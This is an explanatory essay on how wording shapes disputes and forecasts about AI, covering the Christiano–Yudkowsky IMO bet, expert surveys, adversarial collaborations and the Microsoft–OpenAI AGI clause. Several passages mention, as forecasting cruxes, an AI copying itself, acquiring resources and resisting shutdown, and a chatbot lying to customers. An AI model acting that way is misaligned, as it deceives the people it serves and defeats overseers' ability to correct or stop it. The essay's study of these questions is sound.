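AI now does much of the work of AI research and development. Chan and colleagues report figures from Anthropic showing that AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The same figures show that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

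These shares don't show how much faster research is going. If AI writes most of the code but people still wait weeks for training runs, progress may speed up only a little. Kirgis and colleagues' agents ran hundreds of experiments in mid-2026 but then misjudged what they had found, which suggests that some research tasks are much harder to automate than others.

Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation haven't reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though the newest systems are probably getting close. They mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could, by mid-2028, do research projects that take people months, and they think full automation within a few years is a serious possibility. Chan's coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published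 in June 2026, is similar in tone. It says AI is already speeding up the company's work, but that AI able to develop its own successor without people doesn't exist yet and isn't inevitable.

If AI companies published how much faster their research was getting, and how they divided their computing power between experiments and running AI researchers, outsiders could estimate r and σ far better than they can now, without first agreeing on a definition of takeoff.

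### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In September 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something to bet on. Christiano said Yudkowsky's views had done badly at predicting the previous five years, and offered to bet on what would happen by 2025. Yudkowsky asked what they would disagree about. Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in each field, with poor coding assistants followed by slightly better ones. Yudkowsky replied, "You think in a different language than I do." He was more confident about what would happen after AI passed human level than about the years before.

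Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Codex, OpenAI's new coding model. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano said it was a much better demonstration than anything earlier but still not useful. Yudkowsky, who hadn't used it, said Christiano could be right. They seemed to disagree about whether progress had jumped, but they had no agreed measure of usefulness and didn't make a bet.

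That November they found a question with a clear answer. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which high school students attempt six very hard problems. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent, which they later treated as exactly 16. Christiano gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

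Even this bet had a verbal problem. Yudkowsky had at one point talked about AI having the ability by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that July's contest. In a note on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory based on a success late in the year, "we just weren't predicting the same event".

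The problem never came up. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* records that the model solved the first five problems and gave no answer to the sixth. Two days later Google announced the same score on the same five problems. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Willison (2025) judged this equally impressive. Christiano confirmed that he had lost, though his more confident prediction, about the hardest problem, held in both attempts.

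Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano did. On this evidence alone, someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won, the same person should have trusted Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky. Christiano had worked out these numbers in advance, but then withdrew them as a recommendation because neither man had thought very carefully about the question.

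He had also explained in advance why the result would be weak evidence about their main dispute. Few people had invested in AI for proving theorems, so there was hardly a trend for progress to follow or break, and the subject had little economic importance. Still, he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort and social factors than on the smooth growth of models. He had first guessed that gold by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate within a week after looking at old problems. He later pointed out that he had misjudged how hard the problems were, not AI.

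The medal wasn't much of a surprise by the time it came, either. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that AI was already performing at about this level. In May, Google had announced that one of its models had solved a medium-hard problem from that year's American olympiad.

Chalmers's two-way test explains why such a clear result settled so little. Christiano and Yudkowsky would have kept disagreeing about takeoff whether they had agreed in 2021 that an AI would win gold by 2025 or that none would. The medal was at most weak evidence about that dispute, rather than part of it.

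They did look for predictions closer to their disagreement. Yudkowsky named several that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including $10 trillion spent on training a single model and a four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect the first to happen before people had faced the risk of misaligned AI. On growth, he offered a bet in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, giving a 25 percent chance that before 2045 automation would cause four years in a row of growth above 10 percent. This bet is much closer to what they disagree about, but it is hard to pay out because, if Yudkowsky is right, the clearest sign that he has won will come shortly before the world ends.

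## How much disagreement remains once the wording is fixed

Yudkowsky could tell that he and Christiano were using words differently, but people often miss such differences, even with words much plainer than "takeoff". In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimated how many different concepts Americans attach to the names of common animals and famous politicians, and tested whether people notice the differences.

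### What people mean by "finch"

The first experiment had 1,799 participants. Half of them worked with a list of ten animals and half with a list of ten politicians. Each person received one word from the list, such as "finch", and saw every possible pair of the other nine twice. For a pair such as "whale" and "penguin", they said which was more similar to a finch and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree.

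People gave the same answer both times in 88 percent of cases, so they weren't answering at random. Yet two randomly chosen people were as likely to disagree as to agree about a typical pair. Marti and colleagues sorted the participants into groups with similar answers, using a statistical method that adds a group only if the new group improves the explanation of the answers enough to justify the extra complexity. They found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Two random people had a 14 to 70 percent chance of belonging to the same group for the animals and a 13 to 33 percent chance for the politicians.

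A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, produced similar numbers of groups. Most participants agreed that seals are slippery, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

Participants were bad at guessing how many others agreed with them. They expected about two-thirds of people to give the same answer as they did, whether the true share was close to zero or as high as 80 percent. Their guesses rose only for answers that nearly everyone gave.

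The groups probably reflect finer differences than those that cause verbal disputes. Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin will still call the same birds finches. People who disagree about whether Donald Trump is interesting are talking about the same man, and may just have different opinions of him. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people who disagree about this may also mean different things by "interesting".

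The finding about overconfidence doesn't depend on how one counts concepts. People who assume that most others share their answer have little reason to ask what others mean by the question. The study didn't test any words from the debate about AI, but hidden differences in meaning could easily matter more for "understand" than for "finch", because people can point to a finch to show what they mean. Researchers who have had to publish their definitions may be less overconfident than the participants were.

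### Every task or every occupation

Specialists' forecasts can also depend heavily on wording. In the fall of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. The survey, run by AI Impacts, had two questions about when AI would outperform people at everything:

- **High-level machine intelligence** arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
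- **Full automation of labor** arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines "to carry out the task better and more cheaply than human workers".

For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. An occupation seems to be either a complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation.

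The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 (1,714 responses) and of full automation of labor by 2116 (774 responses). The two earlier surveys in the series also found a large gap between the two dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, which had 352 respondents.

| Survey | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence | Even odds of full automation of labor | Gap |
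|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about high-level machine intelligence included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about full automation followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Respondents also had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some may have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. Despite the instructions, others may have assumed that full automation requires businesses to adopt the machines.

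If the last two explanations are right, a researcher who says 2047 and another who says 2116 might not disagree about AI. They would be forecasting different events, so an argument between them would be verbal. But if thinking about surgeons changed people's forecasts, the order of the questions affected what they believed, or at least what they took into account, and the survey can't separate this effect from the others.

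The same survey also shows that the wording of a question can change forecasts without changing what anyone means. A random half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability that it would be reached within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Everyone saw the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, but people who named years gave it even odds of arriving within 17 years, and people who named probabilities gave it even odds within 34. Two researchers who quote 2040 and 2057 may therefore seem to disagree only because they answered different forms of the question. The method of elimination wouldn't reveal this, because they would still quote different years after giving up the term "high-level machine intelligence".

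These effects are larger than that of a remarkable year of progress. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. The dates themselves are no longer useful as forecasts. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Problems within 27 years, but in 2026 Aaronson already counted Millennium Problems among the things AI could solve.

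### Eight weeks of discussion

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried giving people with opposing views the same definitions and plenty of time to argue. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's first attempt, a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, spent four months discussing threats to humanity. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

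Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't taken in the arguments for worrying about AI, while others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a smaller follow-up that tested these explanations in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

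The Institute recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, all AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and in video calls, where each person had to summarize the other's view.

Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition left little room for interpretation. An outcome counted as a catastrophe if humanity went extinct, or if, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. The table gives the median forecasts on this and some related questions.

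| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI beats people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
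| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Forecasts on the main question moved only slightly, and the arguments caused little of that movement. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The disagreement also went well beyond the strict definition of "existential catastrophe". The question about 60 percent of people dying doesn't require extinction or any condition lasting a million years, but the forecasts were still far apart. The ratio between them fell from over 160 to 32, while the gap in percentage points grew.

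The groups agreed that very capable AI would probably exist by 2100, and their forecasts of severe harm over the next thousand years were fairly close. They disagreed mainly about what would happen this century. The skeptics thought AI would take much longer to gain enough power to cause such harm, that killing everyone would be hard, and that people would respond well to the danger.

Part of the dispute was verbal. Several skeptics objected to the idea that only the other group was concerned, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". People who argue over whether AI risk is "high" may therefore disagree less than they think. But a skeptic who calls 1 percent high and a concerned participant who says 25 percent still disagree about the probability.

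### How much a good question can explain

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's forecasts about 2100. They usually looked for questions that would be answered by 2030. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of these. The organizers then turned the most promising ones into four questions that were more rigorous, and participants spent about an hour on each.

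One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair with one person from each side, learning the answer would reduce the gap on average from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5 percent.

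The other 95 percent may still have something to do with the near future. Rosenberg and colleagues give two numerical examples of an informative crux, one for a concerned person and one for a skeptic. The table presents them as answers to the same question, with both people giving a 20 percent chance of a yes.

| | Forecast now | After a yes | After a no | Average afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
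| Concerned | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 25% |
| Skeptic | 1% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24 | 2.8 | 29.3 | 24 |

A yes would bring the two people's forecasts close together and a no would push them further apart, but the average gap would stay the same. This always happens when both people give a question the same odds, unless one of the answers would make the skeptic the more worried of the two. The reason is that each person's current forecast is already the average of what they would think after a yes and after a no. So a crux can matter a lot to both sides without bringing them closer on average.

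This helps explain why short-term questions accomplish so little. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about the near future, as did the two camps at the July 2025 workshop. People who expect the same things to happen by 2030 have little reason to think that the events of those years will bring their views closer. Both groups can also be wrong in the same direction, as when the experts in the tournament expected an AI to win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, so the result in 2025 surprised both.

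Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives similar evidence from a survey with precise questions about that year. People who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than people who expected it by then, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. So a year of clear results had given neither group much reason to change its mind about the longer term.

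### Did they understand each other?

At the end of the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups to list the best arguments on each side, and the lists matched well. Concerned participants knew that skeptics considered extinction hard to bring about and theoretical arguments weak. Skeptics knew that concerned participants considered alignment a hard technical problem and that they thought competition would make companies careless. The researchers treat this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

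The participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues may not have meant the same things by their words. Two people can both write "alignment is hard" and have different ideas of what would count as solving it, just as William James's companions could have repeated each other's sentences about the squirrel while meaning different things by "go round". Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to achieve. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

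The study has other limits. It had only 22 participants, and the Institute had chosen them because they disagreed strongly, so we can't infer from it how much of a typical argument about AI is verbal. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. The study also had no comparison group that argued without agreed definitions, so the definitions may have prevented a good deal of confusion that nobody measured.

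Adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't often end in conversion either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scholars said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs somewhat, and 24 percent reported no change. The other 41 percent or so said it was complicated, sometimes because each theory had changed a little.

### One scenario, many economies

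People can go beyond defining a term and agree to assume the same future for AI before they predict its effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from March 2026, did this for the American economy. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), it surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks.

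The groups agreed on a good deal before anyone specified a scenario. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5 percent a year, above the usual forecast of 2.0 percent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper, reports that economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance.

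Economists' forecasts still differed widely when they all assumed the same scenario for AI progress, which suggests that they don't disagree mainly about how good AI will become. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives their forecasts of labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 percent in 2025. For 2050, the median forecast was 59.2 percent in the slow scenario, 57.0 in the moderate one and 55.0 in the rapid one. Within the rapid scenario, forecasts ranged from 45.5 percent at the 10th percentile to 61.0 percent at the 90th.

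Moving from slow to rapid progress changed the median participation forecast by about 4 points, while forecasts within the rapid scenario spanned more than 15 points. The top of that range is above the median forecast for slow progress. InvestmentNews describes the range as economists' uncertainty, so it may include each economist's own doubts as well as disagreement among them. Either way, much about the economy remains uncertain even when people agree on what AI can do.

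The scenarios describe AI in 2030 and the forecasts are for 2050, so economists still have to predict how quickly businesses will use the technology, what new jobs will appear and what governments will do. Narayanan and Kapoor regard these questions about diffusion as the most important, and a better definition of "rapid progress" wouldn't answer them.

### What does 23 percent mean?

Precise questions can cause verbal disputes of their own. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a forecasting project also run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every month, it surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public about AI. One of its first questions used detailed scenarios. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer.

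The Institute first reported that experts gave this scenario a 23 percent chance. But as a critic pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress AI had made.

The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 23 percent chance that progress will be so rapid that every panelist recognizes it, and that otherwise none will choose the rapid scenario. Ben is certain that progress will be borderline and that 23 out of every 100 panelists will call it rapid. Both would answer 23 percent in the survey, although they expect different futures. This is the reverse of a verbal dispute, because they only appear to agree.

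In an exchange below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the critic thanked the Institute for changing its report. The new wording says that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Both sides could compare the report with the question, and the dispute ended once the two matched. The correction also matters for comparisons with the economists' 14 percent, because that figure is a reported probability, while the panel's 23 percent is an expected share of votes.

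The critic's other complaint was harder to settle. The Institute had summarized the slow scenario as one in which AI is useful but falls short of transformative impact. The critic called it "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". Both were describing the same list of abilities, so they seem to have disagreed mostly about the labels. If they dropped the words "AGI" and "transformative", they could still reasonably ask whether a survey should offer people an option with less progress than the slow scenario.

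In a later edit, the critic added a more extreme example from a 2023 survey by the Institute, in which the wording of a question about existential risk changed the estimated probability by a factor of 750,000. That factor is far larger than the gap between the skeptics and the concerned participants. Different results from two surveys are therefore poor evidence that their respondents disagree, unless the questions were the same. LEAP can avoid this problem by repeating its questions. It did so for the first time in 2026, when it asked again about AI's impact on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

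### Tests that miss the point

Forecasting sites have to decide in advance what will count as a yes, so they are a good place to see definitions fail. By July 2026, more than 1,800 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted when "weakly general AI" would arrive. Their median date was September 2027, and they had left 682 comments. To count, a system must pass several tests that a typical college graduate would find easy. One is a Turing test of the kind a chatbot would have to pass to win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize contest.

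That standard had already caused trouble in Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which asked for the date of the medal itself and which the site eventually resolved as "Ambiguous". A question can look precise because it names a prize and still leave forecasters without an answer.

A definition can also be clear but measure the wrong thing. *AGI When*, a market on the forecasting site Manifold, uses a Turing test to decide when artificial general intelligence has arrived. One trader sold their shares after deciding that the market was "fundamentally flawed". To pass, a model has to convince people that it is human, but companies train their models not to do that, and someone also has to run the test. The trader thought these obstacles could delay a yes by years and had nothing to do with how intelligent the models were. In the same discussion, another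 trader linked to a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence.

The two traders may agree about what each model can do. One is talking about when the market will pay out, and the other about what its title seems to mean. By Chalmers's two-way test, the market is part of a dispute about intelligence only for people who would change their verdict on a model if it passed or failed the Turing test. For anyone else, it concerns a separate and less interesting question.

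A broad question leaves judges to decide what the words mean, but the answer to a narrow one may depend on details that nobody cares about, and it is difficult to avoid both problems. Even on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders discussed whether a new model could win by solving the latest contest's problems after the event.

The adversarial collaboration also used questions that people could read in different ways. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on LessWrong wondered whether the crux about dangerous abilities required an AI to break into secure computing centers or only required copies of it to restart one another, which is much easier. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people's expectations affect how they read such questions. If asked to suppose that an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying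 a powerful government, while a skeptic may imagine a harmless incident that technically qualifies. They would then be updating on different events, and part of their remaining disagreement would be verbal.

### Different starting points

People can keep disagreeing for reasons that have nothing to do with wording. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann that gives conditions under which such disagreement is impossible. If two perfectly rational people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them, then those current probabilities must be equal. Real people may not be that rational, and they may not start with the same probabilities.

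The skeptics and the concerned participants seem to have started from very different assumptions. The skeptics assumed by default that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out. Each side could accept the other's history. They disagreed about which part of it AI resembles, and about how far to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. Both disagreements can be stated without the usual contested terms, but no single observation before 2030 is likely to settle them.

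Social influence may also play a part. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Giving weight to peers' views can be reasonable, since a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably learned something. But the members of each group might also be waiting for one another to change their minds first.

Differences in values affect these disputes less directly. People can forecast extinction without judging how bad it would be, but they need that judgment to decide what to do about it. One skeptic thought policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity was 1 percent or 25 percent, because both were far too high. So people can disagree widely about the probability and still support the same precautions.

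None of these studies directly measures how much of the disagreement about AI is verbal. To do that, researchers could assign pairs of opponents at random to argue with or without agreed definitions, then ask all of them the same precise questions. They would also have to ask each person how they understood the questions, since people readily assume that others read a question the same way they do.

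## When the word itself matters

Forecasters who read a question differently can usually rewrite it, but companies that read a contract differently often can't, because one of the readings may cost one of them a great deal of money. Chalmers gives the example of a Monty Python sketch in which a man who has paid for an argument complains that he is getting only contradiction. He and the person contradicting him may agree about everything they have said, but they can't simply stop using the word "argument", because it determines whether the customer has got what he paid for.

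The same problem has higher stakes in law, where what counts as "murder" or "marriage" can change people's lives. Some words also matter outside the law because of their associations. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) compare two definitions of torture. The United Nations defined it as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The US Justice Department once required pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important body function. Two officials who each used a different definition could agree on what waterboarding does to a prisoner but disagree on whether it is torture. Distinguishing the two senses explains their dispute, but they still have to decide which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners.

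### What words ought to mean

Chalmers uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's phrase "the ethics of terminology" for questions about what words ought to mean. Ideal thinkers might reason equally well whatever words they used, but he says that for everyone else, the accepted meaning of an important word affects which ideas get attention, which questions are easy to raise and which conclusions come naturally.

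He thinks the astronomers who argued over Pluto had a dispute of this kind. They had to decide whether "planet" would serve its scientific and cultural roles better if it included Pluto. Similarly, two people could agree about everything that goes on when people choose, yet disagree about what "free will" should mean. One might think the term helps people judge actions and want it to mean the ability to do what one wants, so that people have free will. The other might think the term supports harsh punishment and want it to mean the ability to ultimately originate one's choices, so that people lack it.

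This is compatible with Chalmers's view that once we know which capacities play which roles, it matters little which of them we call "intelligence". His view is about understanding, and a name can change how a court or a customer treats a system without adding to anyone's understanding of it.

### Arguing about a word by using it

People can argue about what a word should mean without ever mentioning its meaning. Plunkett and Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation. In one of their examples, Oscar and Callie have both tasted the chili they are cooking. Oscar says it's spicy, and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, but no prior fact determines how hot chili has to be to count as spicy in their kitchen, so they are settling that by talking. It matters to them because cooks who agree that a dish is spicy usually stop adding spice.

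Oscar and Callie may each be saying something true by their own standard, so it can seem odd that they disagree. Plunkett and Sundell explain this with an example that has nothing to do with definitions. One person says there is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom, and another says no, there are two. On a common theory of number words, "one" strictly means "at least one", so both sentences are true. But the first speaker has also conveyed that there is exactly one, which is false. In the same way, Oscar conveys that they should use "spicy" in a way that covers this chili, and Callie conveys that they shouldn't, so they disagree even if both of their sentences are true.

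An argument about usage isn't always a negotiation. If a visitor asks what counts as tall in your country, you might point to the physicist Richard Feynman across the room and say, "Feynman is tall." Someone who contradicts you is disputing how people there already use the word, and the two of you could find out who is right. (Miller groups disputes about how to use a word, such as "literally", under the heading "non-merely verbal".)

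Plunkett and Sundell also discuss a debate on sports radio over whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the 20th century's greatest athletes. Everyone knew how fast he was and which races he had won. Plunkett and Sundell think the callers were arguing about the word "athlete", probably because they disagreed about whom to honor. In their view, saying the argument was really about whether horses deserve that sort of praise confuses the topic of an argument with the reason for having it. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to choose a car, but the argument is still about Subarus.

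Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can’t Do*, objects that negotiating over how to use a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Simple cases seem to support this. Two officials who define torture in the same way can still disagree about whether it is ever justified, and two editors can argue over whether to print "AI" or "A.I." even if they share the same values. So finding that people are negotiating over a word doesn't tell us what else they disagree about, or how much it matters.

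### What would change if the word went the other way?

Chalmers says that when people suspect a dispute is verbal, they often ask what depends on it. One can make this a test by keeping every other fact the same, reversing the decision about whether the word applies, and listing what anyone would then do differently. If James's companions had decided that the man didn't go round the squirrel, nobody would have done anything differently, so their dispute was merely verbal. But if Oscar concedes that the chili isn't spicy, Callie will add more chili powder.

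A test of whether a word matters should keep the other facts the same. A company might withdraw a chatbot after deciding that it had lied to customers. The word "lied" affected that decision if company policy requires withdrawal only for lies, but not if the company would have withdrawn the chatbot anyway because of what it told them.

When the list isn't empty, it helps to ask whether anything already settles what the word means. A judge applying a contract that clearly defines the word can look up the definition, while the people drafting the contract have to choose one. In many real cases, a definition exists but leaves the difficult part open.

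### Microsoft, OpenAI and AGI

For years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the meaning of "AGI". Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". According to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Microsoft's commercial rights would end once AGI was achieved.

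OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This may be good enough for a mission statement, but a court would have to decide questions such as how many kinds of work make up "most" and whether physical work counts. Fortune (2025) gives OpenAI's public definition as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. That version is easier to satisfy because it leaves out physical work and only requires the system to match humans.

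The Information reported in December 2024, in a passage Willison quotes, that a 2023 agreement between the companies used a very different standard. Under it, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

The subscript gambit shows how far apart these standards are. Let AGI₁ be a system that meets the charter's definition and AGI₂ one that meets the profit test. A company with a mediocre chatbot and an excellent advertising business might have AGI₂ but not AGI₁. A system that outperformed people at most work would be AGI₁, but if competitors gave away something just as good, it might never earn enough to be AGI₂. The profit test is absurd as a definition of intelligence but makes more sense as a contract term, since investors presumably cared less about how clever the system was than about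 getting their returns before their rights ran out.

Fortune reports that OpenAI, which stood to benefit from declaring that it had reached AGI, could originally make that decision alone. Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI had planned to declare AGI prematurely by releasing a coding agent. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure, and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. The companies also made less depend on a declaration by letting Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* lists revenue sharing and rights to research methods among the things a verified declaration could still end.

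| Period | Who decided whether AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would lose if it had |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI, reportedly with a $100 billion profit test from 2023 | Commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| From October 2025 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | Exclusive rights, its share of revenue, and rights to confidential research methods (which would otherwise last through 2030) |
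| From April 27, 2026 | Apparently nobody needed to | Apparently nothing |

A panel can take a decision away from an interested party, but it can't make a vague definition precise. A panel applying the profit test would have needed mainly accountants. To apply the charter's definition, the experts would first have had to settle what "most" work means, partly by interpreting the word and partly by negotiating over it.

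In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. In April they announced new terms. Microsoft's license would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and notes that The Verge came to the same conclusion.

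If they are right, a dispute between the two companies over whether OpenAI had built AGI would have been worth billions of dollars in March 2026 and might have been merely verbal in May. Neither the models nor the meaning of "AGI" had to change. The companies had in effect applied the method of elimination to their contract by replacing a word they might have fought over with dates and a limit on payments.

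### A ban on superintelligence

A legislature that wants to ban something has to define it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. A system counts if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also counts if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

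The first definition is much broader than most uses of the word. Bostrom reserves it for an intellect that far outperforms people in almost every area of thought that matters. Even strong AGI, as both camps in the "normal technology" debate define it, must match top humans at virtually everything they do. The summary doesn't specify whether a system has to match experts or average people, or how many tasks count as a broad range. So on a generous reading, a chatbot that writes, translates, programs and solves mathematics problems as well as most adults already qualifies.

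In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report, Cappelletti (2026) describes the first kind of system as one that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. That may be only a loose paraphrase, but the choice of word would matter in the law itself. A system that equaled people without surpassing them would be illegal if the law said "match or exceed" and might be legal if it said "exceed".

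By this test, the word "superintelligent" clearly matters here. Suppose a company has an advanced model, and everyone agrees about what it can do. If the model isn't superintelligent, the company would have to pause development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would then need approval to deploy it. If it is superintelligent, it would be permanently banned, and the department would supervise its destruction. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

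*Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, focuses on another part of the bill, which would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics, any one of which is enough, and the first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The article concludes that, by Sanders and Casar's own account, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies have already built. It adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

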